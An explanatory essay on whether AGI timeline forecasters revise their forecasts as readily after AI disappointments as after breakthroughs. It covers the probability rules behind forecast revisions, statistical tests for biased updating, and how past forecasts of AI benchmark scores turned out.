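# Do AGI forecasters update as readily on AI disappointments as on breakthroughs?

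## What does it mean to update asymmetrically on AI progress?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most purely cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many people and organisations publish timeline forecasts, which give either an arrival date or the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. They revise these forecasts as companies release new AI systems and researchers test them.

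A forecaster updates asymmetrically if news in one direction moves the forecast more than equally surprising news in the other. For example, a forecaster might bring the expected date of AGI forward by two years after an unexpectedly strong result, but push it back by only one year after an equally unexpected weak one. The reverse pattern is also asymmetric. It is hard to tell whether AGI forecasters do either, because a forecast can move in several senses and the same result can be good news to one forecaster and bad news to another.

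### Median dates and deadline probabilities

Most published forecasts give a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. A forecaster may instead give a deadline probability, the chance that AGI will have arrived by a fixed date, such as 15% by the start of 2029. Both are points on the same curve, which gives the chance of arrival by each future date.

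How large a revision looks can depend on which part of the forecast is quoted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a revision to his forecast for full AI R&D automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the research and engineering work of an AI company. At the start of 2025 he had put the chance of reaching it at about 25% by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. By August he had cut these to 15% and 45%. His probability for 2029 fell by two fifths, while his median date moved somewhat past the start of 2033.

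The two measures can move in opposite directions. Greenblatt considered an argument that a year of fast but steady progress makes a very early arrival less likely, since that would probably need a sudden jump, but makes arrival by 2033 more likely, since it gives more reason to trust the fast trend. He thought the argument was reasonable but judged that the absence of a jump outweighed it. A forecaster who weighed the same year differently could have lowered the 2029 probability and moved the median earlier in one revision.

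A deadline probability can also fail to show where the median has moved. In November 2026 Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That moved his median from 2028 to an earlier date, but the new figure doesn't show how much earlier.

"Earlier" and "later" describe the forecast date, while "shorter" and "longer", as in "short timelines", describe the time remaining until then. A forecaster who predicts 2033 in January of two successive years has a timeline one year shorter the second time, even though the forecast date hasn't changed.

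### Who publishes forecasts

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews several groups of forecasters and finds none of them especially reliable. The leaders of AI companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, but their optimism also helps them raise money. Academic researchers are a broader group with no particular skill at forecasting, and their answers are not always consistent. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Superforecasters have an unusually good record at predicting political events, but many know little about AI. Metaculus, an online platform, averages the predictions of whoever chooses to answer, and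 those people tend to be unusually interested in AI.

A smaller group of forecasters, including Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, publish their reasoning along with their numbers. *AI 2027*, the project's widely read scenario, describes AI companies automating their own research in 2027.

These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing. The Metaculus definition of AGI has four conditions. One involves robotics, and none requires the system to carry out long projects by itself. The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones separately. One is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Two forecasters may therefore disagree because they use different definitions. It is safer to compare one forecaster's successive forecasts of the same milestone.

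### The sequence since 2020

From 2020 to 2024, forecasts moved mostly earlier in every group that 80,000 Hours reviewed. Excitement peaked in early 2025, after OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It then faded, and over 2025 as a whole forecasts moved mostly later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributed this partly to the models' failure to extend their gains in mathematics and coding to messier work, and partly to the cost of running them for longer and longer on each problem. In 2026 forecasts moved earlier again, first because AI agents that write software with little supervision turned out to be far more useful than most people had expected, and in November because of new estimates of how fast AI companies were progressing. AGI forecasters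 do sometimes move their forecasts later, then, but it remains unclear whether they do so as readily as they move them earlier.

### Surprise, and the reception of GPT-5

A result should change a forecast only to the extent of the surprise, which is the difference between the result and what the forecaster expected. Here, a breakthrough is a result that exceeds the forecaster's expectations and a disappointment is one that falls short of them, regardless of how the press described it. "Good" and "bad" news refer to how well the AI performed, not to whether anyone should welcome the result.

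An impressive result can therefore be fully expected. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, six months after his first episode, Wiblin sorted the year's evidence by whether he had expected it. He was impressed that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every four months, but he had expected this, so it did not change his forecast. He told listeners that how much the evidence as a whole should change their own forecasts depended on what they had been predicting.

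Forecasters can sometimes measure how surprising a result is by checking what probability they gave it beforehand. In November 2026, METR, which measures AI capabilities, published an estimate of the speed of progress at the AI company Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to mean that AI assistance had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Even the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by that month below 4%.

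Few forecasters record their expectations so clearly. Without such a record, people can easily mistake the public mood about a result for how far it differed from what forecasters expected. The two differed greatly for OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025.

According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) described months of such build-up. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported a crisis of trust. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the model "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Many of the complaints, however, came from users who missed the older models that had served them as therapists and friends, and had little to do with when AGI would arrive.

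The measurements were much less dramatic. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, based on how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. It found both gains consistent with the longer-term trend. The later gain was about 4.6 doublings, compared with 5.2 for the earlier one, and took a few months less. On this measure, Altman's promise was not far off. GPT-5 did less well on other tests. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed that the time horizon was in line with past trends but pointed out that the model failed to beat a competitor, Grok 4, on a test of abstract reasoning.

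Greenblatt's reaction is the most instructive because he had written down what he expected. He had thought it plausible that the best systems would have a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and they fell well short. He moved his forecast later, even though he estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days during 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, which put progress on or above trend. Someone who had expected progress to stall soon after GPT-4 should have moved their forecast earlier on the same evidence, which Greenblatt himself counted against an early stall.

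The direction of an update also depends on the measure a forecaster uses. While Lifland and colleagues were reporting a large upside surprise in November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google showed AI falling increasingly behind influential forecasts. A forecaster who follows METR's estimates and one who follows OpenAI's internal data could both update properly and still move in opposite directions.

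### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint that forecasters treat good and bad news differently can mean any of four things:

1. **Frequency:** they moved earlier more often than later.
2. **Responsiveness:** they moved further, per unit of surprise, after breakthroughs than after disappointments.
3. **Speed:** they moved sooner after good results than after poor ones.
4. **Announcement:** they published earlier dates more readily than later ones.

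Each has a mirror image, in which forecasters favour later dates, and any of them could be true without the others.

How often forecasters move their AGI dates earlier rather than later is the easiest asymmetry to check, but it is the weakest evidence of bias because they should keep moving earlier if AI keeps beating expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Still, a long run of moves in one direction raises a separate problem, because forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will move next.

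Unequal responsiveness comes closest to what people usually mean by bias. Suppose a forecaster expects the best system at the end of the year to have a time horizon of eight hours. If it is sixteen, she moves her median AGI date a year earlier. If it is four, she moves it six months later. Each result differs from her expectation by a factor of two, but she moves her date twice as far for the good one.

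Calendar years are an awkward unit for measuring updates, because a forecast date can move later without limit but cannot move earlier than today. If AGI is eight years off at the expected pace, doubling the pace brings it four years closer and halving the pace puts it eight years further away. An even-handed forecaster could therefore make larger updates towards later dates than towards earlier ones, and one whose updates were equal in years might be favouring early dates. Responding more to one surprise than to another is a bias only if both were equally informative, and surprises of the same size may not be. A strong result proves that somebody can build a system that good, but a weak one may reflect a commercial decision. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that with GPT-5, OpenAI might have wanted the cheapest model that could match its competitors.

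Differences in speed are similarly hard to interpret. A breakthrough usually has a release date, but the failure of reasoning models to generalise became apparent only gradually over 2025, so a forecaster who took months to act on it may have been following the evidence as it arrived. Delay is a fault when the evidence was already plain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made that criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026, but he aimed it at people who were moving their forecasts earlier. He thought many of them were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, those forecasters were slow to act on good results, which is the reverse of the speed claim listed above.

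The announcement claim concerns what forecasters publish, which may differ from what they believe. A person can revise privately in both directions and write a post about only one of them. The AI Futures Project has partly guarded against this by planning regular updates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier and carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) came out in August even though the forecasts had hardly changed. Most forecasters keep no such schedule. Some also have a good reason to announce earlier dates faster. Anyone who believes that a dangerous technology is a year away will want to say so at once, but announcing that the date has moved later is less urgent. This is not an error of judgement, but it skews any count of published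 revisions.

### Why it matters to people who use the forecasts

The right correction depends on which of the four claims is true. If forecasters respond too strongly to breakthroughs, a date published after a run of strong releases is probably too early, and a reader should discount it. If they are slow to absorb disappointments, a reader should distrust a date that didn't change during a poor year. If the imbalance is only in what they announce, each forecaster's date may be sound even though the headlines give the wrong overall impression, and the remedy is to ask forecasters who have said nothing lately what they now think. If forecasters have merely moved their dates earlier more often than later because AI did better than they expected, that pattern is no reason to correct their dates.

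People already act on these revisions. Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development if their new forecast was right. In 2023, Wiblin declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause. In July 2026, after shortening his own timeline by about a year, he said the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the downsides. An error of a year or two in either direction could change such a judgement. Mowshowitz tells planners that a plan is bad if it assumes AI will not advance very rapidly in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

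## Can a forecaster move in one direction for years without being biased?

A forecaster can move her expected date of AGI earlier year after year without being biased. Probability theory requires only that her current probability equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold in future. She may therefore expect to move in one direction, provided that a less likely but larger move in the other direction balances it. People often assume a stricter rule, that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because a forecaster who could predict it should apparently have made it already.

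### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). A page of the same title on the forum LessWrong gives the rule's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

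The derivation is short. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by the start of 2030, and let E be the event that the next major AI release is at least as good as the trend predicts. E either happens or it doesn't, so the probability of H has two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(H|E) for the probability of H given E, this yields:

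P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the forecaster's probability today. The right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold after the release, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Rearranging shows what has to balance:

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not E)] × P(not E)

The size of the possible rise multiplied by its chance must equal the size of the possible fall multiplied by its chance.

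Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by the start of 2030. A major release is due next week, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be on trend, in which case she will go up to 33%. Her possible forecasts after the release, weighted by their chances, must average to her current 30%, so she must drop to 18% if it disappoints (0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 18 = 30). She will therefore probably go up by 3 points, with a 20% chance of going down by 12.

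Someone who watched her through three or four ordinary releases might see her move only towards earlier arrival and conclude that she ignores bad news, when there has been none. Whether she is biased depends on how far she lowers her probability when a release disappoints. If she lowers it only to 25%, her probability after the next release will average 31.4%, not 30%. She gains an average of 1.4 points per release only because more releases have taken place.

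### When the direction is predictable

Yudkowsky has himself treated predictable updating as a fault. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky described a lifetime of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and said he would rather his own beliefs followed a random walk. Lewis replies that only the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities has to equal the current one. If those possibilities are skewed, a rational forecaster will usually move in a predictable direction.

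His example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January of that year, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election, presumably because most of what she has seen favours him. She should therefore expect the next piece of news to favour him too. If it does, she moves to 63%. If it doesn't, she is more surprised and moves further, to 54%. The two moves balance if good news for Macron is twice as likely as bad. Good news still raises her probability a little, even though she expected it, because she wasn't certain of it.

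Lewis generalises this to anyone who expects to know more later and isn't at 50% now. Because evidence tends to point towards the truth, she should usually expect to move towards the outcome she already thinks more likely. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance should expect to drift upwards, while one who gives it 10% should expect to drift downwards. This defends the confident forecaster whose dates keep moving earlier, but it is a weak defence of a sceptic who started at 10% and has been climbing ever since. He was expecting to move down, so either the evidence surprised him repeatedly or he had started too low.

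Even a sceptic will probably raise her forecast at first if she thinks AGI depends on a step that is likely to happen. Suppose she is 80% sure that AI agents will become reliable within a year. If they do, she gives AGI by 2030 a 12.5% chance, and if they don't, she gives it none. Her probability today is therefore 10%, and she will probably raise it to 12.5% within the year. After that, if nothing else happens, it will probably fall towards zero as the deadline approaches.

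However, the larger the rise, the smaller the chance a forecaster can consistently give it. Suppose a forecaster at probability p thinks there is a chance q that she will later hold a probability at least x times as high. Her average future probability is then at least q × x × p, since the remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. She should never give more than a 50% chance to her probability doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold. The sceptic in the last example gives an 80% chance to a rise from 10% to 12.5%, which is the most the limit allows for a 1.25-fold rise. Someone who moved from 5% to 40% for the same deadline should have given that move at most a one in eight chance beforehand. One such move doesn't prove bias, since people sometimes meet unlikely evidence, but a forecaster who thought the eventual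 evidence quite likely should already have been above 5%.

No similar limit applies to falls. A forecaster at 20% can, without being biased, expect a three-in-four chance that her probability will halve to 10%, if she also expects a one-in-four chance that it will rise to 50%. So for forecasters who think AGI by some date is unlikely, frequent falls are easier to defend than frequent rises of the same proportion.

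A lopsided distribution can explain a run of updates in one direction, but only up to a point. If each release independently has an 80% chance of being on trend, the chance of five in a row is about a third, and the chance of ten in a row is about 11%. A forecaster who raised their probability after ten successive releases, while always claiming to see a one-in-five risk of disappointment, was either fairly lucky or overstated the risk. Downward drift can last much longer. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening for 20 years, and each year without it lowers the probability that it will happen by a fixed date.

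For years of movement in one direction to be unbiased, a large reversal also has to be possible. Towards AI's *Bayesian Updating and the “Picture Becomes Clearer” Analogy* contrasts two cases. In the first, the probability that an earthquake will strike by a given date declines smoothly until one strikes, then jumps to 1. In the second, news can only change a probability slightly, so the changes have to go both ways, as they do with share prices. A forecaster who says no single result could change her view much cannot use the earthquake case to justify moving in one direction for years.

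### Why a median date moves later by itself

The rule applies to deadline probabilities but not to median dates, which can move later every year even if the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 6.7%. At that rate, it has an even chance of arriving within ten years, so at the start of 2026 her median date is the start of 2036. After a year without AGI, the chance per year hasn't changed, so the median is still ten years away, at the start of 2037. Her median date will move one year later every year until AGI arrives, even without any bad news.

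Her deadline probability follows the rule throughout. At the start of 2026 she gives a 50% chance of AGI by the start of 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, with nine years left, she gives 46.4%. That drop balances the 6.7% chance that AGI would have arrived during the year and raised her probability to 100%, because 0.067 × 100 + 0.933 × 46.4 comes to 50.

The rate of drift depends on the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a second forecaster is sure AGI will arrive within 20 years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely. His median is the start of 2036. A year later, 19 years remain, so his median is nine and a half years away, in the middle of 2036. It moves half a year later for each year that passes without AGI.

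When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster's median date has to move later, far enough to take in half of the probability that has expired. In general, the move in years is half the chance she gave to AGI arriving that year, divided by the chance she gave to it arriving in the year around her median. A forecaster who gave 2% to the year that passed and 6% to the year around her median should therefore move her date about two months later, while one who thought AGI impossible that year shouldn't move it at all.

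A forecaster who keeps the same date may therefore have shortened her timeline. If the first forecaster still says 2036 at the start of 2027, she has raised her yearly chance of AGI from 6.7% to 7.4%, and something must have persuaded her. A forecaster who moves her date later may also have responded to good news, if she moves it by less than the passage of time alone would have. When forecasters moved their dates later over 2025, part of the shift may have come from the passage of time rather than from disappointment.

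Deadline probabilities drift too, but the drift is easy to calculate. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) gives the formula for an event with a constant rate of arrival. If q is the probability that the event will *not* happen by the deadline, the new value is q raised to the power of the fraction of time remaining. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance with four years to go has q at 0.7. A year later she should have 0.7 to the power of three quarters, or about 0.765, which leaves a 23.5% chance of AGI. After two years she should be at 16% and after three at 8.5%. If she is still at 30% after a year, she has updated upward in response to something encouraging.

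The same essay allows for rates that change. A country with 160 nuclear warheads cannot have 200 without first having 161, so its chance of reaching 200 on any given day is small at first and grows. Many people likewise expect AGI to follow several earlier milestones. If those milestones fail to appear, their probability of AGI by a given deadline should fall slowly at first and faster near the deadline.

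Unlike the median, the *mean* arrival date does obey the rule, because it is an average. But it is of little practical use here, because hardly anyone publishes one, and a forecaster who gives any chance to AGI never arriving has no mean date.

### The dispute over "just update all the way"

Some people who follow these arguments think that a forecaster who notices a trend in her own revisions should move straight to the end of it. By the rule, if she is at 30% today and expects, on average, to be at 45% next year, she should be at 45% today. A forecaster who has gone from 10% to 20% to 30%, and who privately expects to be at 40% soon, is holding back a conclusion she has already reached. Mowshowitz makes this kind of complaint about forecasters who were late to move their dates earlier.

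*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that a steady trend in someone's forecasts may be correct at every step. Its example is someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first discovers, at some unpredictable moment, how to make it safe. Her probability of catastrophe rises slightly with each month that passes without the discovery, and would fall sharply if a convincing one were made. If she extrapolated the rise and moved to near certainty now, she would be ignoring the chance of that discovery.

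The essay accepts that a large, sudden update is sometimes right. If a forecaster is sceptical because of one obstacle, such as AI systems' inability to keep track of a long task, and that obstacle is overcome, she should move at once to the probability she would have held without it, not retreat a few points at a time while she looks for another. The essay argues that outsiders can rarely tell whether a forecaster is in this position, because forecasters seldom set out their full reasoning and critics seldom read it when they do.

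A reader of the essay suggested that a steady trend may also come from counting the same evidence more than once, in which case the right correction is to move back. Suppose ten forecasters bring their dates forward after reading one new estimate of the pace of AI progress, and announce it over the following two months. An eleventh, who hasn't studied the estimate, moves a little earlier after each announcement. Each step is reasonable by itself, since another person's change of mind is some evidence, but by the end she may have moved much further than the estimate justified. Extrapolating her trend would then take her even further in the wrong direction. This is a serious possibility for AGI forecasters, because they are few and read one another.

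A forecaster's record of revisions isn't enough to tell which of these accounts fits her. It helps to ask what result would make her reverse, how far she would then move and how likely she thinks that result is. The 30% forecaster in the example would move 12 points after a release below trend, which she gives one chance in five. If a forecaster can't name such a result, the argument for updating all the way is much stronger. It also helps to ask where each piece of evidence came from and whether several pieces trace back to the same test.

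Moving ahead of the crowd can look wiser than it is. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-informed crowd says 90%, and nine of the ten events happen. A forecaster who said 99% on every question will see the crowd move towards her nine times. She still does worse on the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. She scores 0.196 and the crowd scores 0.180, because her one confident miss raises her score by more than her nine slightly better forecasts lower it. People who forecast very early AGI and have since seen others move towards them may have had better judgement, but that movement is weak evidence of it.

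### A fair test of responsiveness

A test of asymmetric updating has to separate how often good news came from how strongly a forecaster reacted to it. It can run as follows:

1. Before a result is known, the forecaster writes down what she expects and how uncertain she is. She also gives a deadline probability for AGI, and says what it would become after a strong result and after a weak one.
2. When the result arrives, the tester measures the surprise in units of her own uncertainty. If she expected a time horizon of eight hours and thought it two-thirds likely to fall between four and sixteen, then sixteen hours is one unit above her expectation and four hours is one unit below it.
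3. The tester records her new probability for the same deadline, removes the change that the passage of time would have caused, and converts the rest to log-odds.
4. The tester compares the size of her revisions with the size of the surprises, separately for breakthroughs and disappointments.

The conversion needs some explanation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, p/(1 − p), so 75% is odds of 3. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more likely the result was if AGI is coming by the deadline than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

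new log-odds = old log-odds + logarithm of the likelihood ratio

The same evidence therefore moves every forecaster by the same amount in log-odds, wherever she starts, but by different amounts in percentage points. Evidence that triples the odds takes one forecaster from 10% to 25%, another from 50% to 75% and a third from 90% to just over 96%. A tester who measured the changes in percentage points would think the third had barely responded to the evidence.

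One Metaculus question used this scale, defining a surprising jump in AI progress as a tripling, within two months, of the odds on an earlier question about machines matching human experts. This definition counted only rises, and because it measured surprise by how far the forecasters moved, it couldn't detect a surprise to which they failed to respond.

Log-odds can also mislead. Conservation of expected evidence balances probabilities, not log-odds, so an unbiased forecaster's upward and downward revisions needn't be equal in size on this scale. The forecaster at 30% moves up by 0.14 when she goes to 33% and down by 0.67 when she goes to 18%. A tester who compared only those two numbers would conclude that she reacts nearly five times as strongly to bad news, though she is following the rule exactly. Even when good and bad results are equally likely and move her by ten points each way,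 to 40% or 20%, her log-odds rise by 0.44 or fall by 0.54.

This is why the first step asks for conditional forecasts. Each revision should be compared with the one the forecaster committed to. Suppose that she goes to 33% after an on-trend release, as promised, but only to 25% after a disappointment. She has then made 100% of the first promised revision but only 38% of the second, a change of 0.25 instead of 0.67. This shows asymmetric updating without any assumption about how informative the release really was.

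Without conditional forecasts, a tester has to measure how much forecasters revise per unit of surprise, which can reveal only large differences. The tester should at least compare surprises of similar size. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. A forecaster with this habit might favor neither good nor bad news. But if breakthroughs came as a few big shocks and disappointments as many small ones, she would seem to underreact to breakthroughs and overreact to disappointments.

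The comparison also needs a fixed deadline, because one revision can change the odds much more for one year than for another, as Greenblatt's did in August 2025. Comparing one forecaster's 2029 figures with another's 2033 figures will produce differences in responsiveness that come only from the choice of year.

### What the economists' tests can add

Economists have studied forecast revisions for decades, mostly for growth and inflation. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus tested whether successive revisions of the same forecast are correlated. If an upward revision this month tends to be followed by another next month, the forecaster is absorbing news too slowly. This test puts the complaint about predictable movement in statistical form, and it avoids the usual misreading because it considers the average size of the next revision as well as its direction. Testing for asymmetry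 would mean examining what follows upward and downward revisions separately. Forecasters who were slow to accept only disappointments would show continued movement after downward revisions but not after upward ones. The test has to use the probability of AGI by a fixed date, because the median date drifts later even for a forecaster who updates correctly.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), compared forecast revisions with the errors that remained afterwards. If outcomes tend to exceed forecasts that have just gone up and fall short of those that have just gone down, the forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. This test needs a known outcome, so it can't yet be used on AGI forecasts, but it can be used on forecasts of benchmark scores or time horizons, many of which have a known answer within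 a year. A group's average forecast can respond too slowly even if every member responds properly, because each of them has seen only part of the news. A slow-moving community prediction on Metaculus therefore doesn't show that individual users update too little.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin define two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, p. *Uncertainty* is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty. Their method can be used without knowing the outcome or judging what the news meant.

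The running example satisfies this. At 30%, the forecaster's uncertainty is 0.21. After the release, it will be 0.2211 if she goes to 33% (an 80% chance) or 0.1476 if she goes to 18% (a 20% chance). The weighted average is 0.2064, so she expects her uncertainty to fall by 0.0036. Her expected movement, 0.8 × 0.03² + 0.2 × 0.12², is also 0.0036. Too much movement relative to the fall in uncertainty points to overreaction or forgetting what one knew before, while too little points to underreaction or reading new evidence in the light of old beliefs.

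When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found about 20% more movement than there should have been. Forecasters in that group usually erred by changing their minds too much, and Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters have a similar fault. It would therefore be a mistake to assume from the start that AGI forecasters update too slowly.

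The test has a serious weakness for studying asymmetry, though, because, as its authors acknowledge, other methods are better at detecting a drift towards one particular outcome. In their formula, excess movement measures a tendency to return towards 50%. A forecaster who is biased towards early AGI will therefore seem to move too much while she is below 50%, because her bias carries her towards the middle, and too little once she is above it. At exactly 50%, the test cannot detect any bias in her next step, however large. Pooling sceptics with believers could make the same bias cancel out in the results.

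The test is also of little use for published dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could come from a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A forecaster whose expected date goes from 2032 to 2045 and back isn't necessarily irrational. To judge the sequence, we would need to know how uncertain she was each time, which a date alone doesn't show. The test would also miss someone who ignores an entire body of evidence, such as data on how AI performs in real work, whatever that evidence shows, because she is still updating correctly on the information she uses.

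Finally, the test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, relying on it only when total movement is at least 3. A revision of five percentage points contributes 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such revisions. No individual's AGI forecasts come close. Questions that resolve add movement much faster, because the last step goes to 0 or 1. About 15 of them, each starting at 30%, would be expected to reach the threshold, so short-term questions about AI progress are again better suited to the test. Lewis suggests a simple check for the same sort of data. If people's first forecasts on many questions are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but their later forecasts are increasingly underconfident, they are updating too slowly.

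### What spoils the test

A forecaster who changes her definition of AGI can appear to have changed her mind about AI progress. If she used to mean a system that passes certain exams, and now means one that can run a company's research, her date should move later even after a year of excellent results. Only she can correct for this, by restating her old forecast under the new definition.

In a group forecast, a change of participants causes the same problem. The average date moves earlier if enthusiasts join or sceptics leave, even if nobody has revised a forecast. Participants who stay but stop updating their forecasts cause a less obvious error. In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which introduced a button for renewing old forecasts, Metaculus observed that some forecasts "grow stale". If someone gives a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date and never updates it, that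 probability becomes too high as time passes without AGI. The forecaster can then seem optimistic when they have only neglected the forecast.

Rounding hides small revisions but not large ones. If the forecaster at 30% reports only to the nearest 10%, her rise to 33% disappears and her fall to 18% appears as a fall to 20%. A reader would conclude that she responds only to disappointments. Similarly, a forecaster who gives dates in whole years may show no change after news that shifted her estimate by four months. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding usually had a small effect on their own measure, but the direction varied from case to case, so a tester cannot simply subtract it.

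The hardest problem is that few independent events have occurred. Every AGI forecaster saw the arrival of reasoning models and GPT-5. When a hundred forecasters revise their forecasts after one release, they are all responding to the same surprise, so anything unusual about that release affects every revision. A comparison between breakthroughs and disappointments needs several of each, of similar size, with expectations that people wrote down in advance. Asking the same forecasters about many separate results, every few months, would help much more than adding forecasters.

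## Did AI progress surprise forecasters more often on the upside?

AI progress exceeded most forecasters' expectations more often than it fell short. Since 2021, several groups have forecast what AI would achieve by given dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Superforecasters, and to a lesser extent AI experts, repeatedly underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. People who already expected AGI within a few years did better, though some of them expected too much in 2025. A forecaster who mostly underestimated AI should have moved her AGI date mostly earlier, even if she gave disappointments and breakthroughs equal weight.

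### Exam scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of their forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of whether image recognition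 can withstand deliberate tampering.

The MATH miss looks larger than it should, partly because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. An earlier deadline would have shrunk the miss. A record score also can't fall, so with the record at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. A fairer measure of the surprise is how unlikely forecasters had thought the result, and by that measure it was still large. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, four years after the actual result.

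Some forecasters did much better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reported that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU. In mid-2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

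### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up its AGI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. The participants stopped revising their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute later reported the probabilities that forecasters had given these results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given the scores that AI systems reached a 9.3% chance on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. AI experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance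 and experts 8.6%.

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were 32 to 60 times the actual amount.

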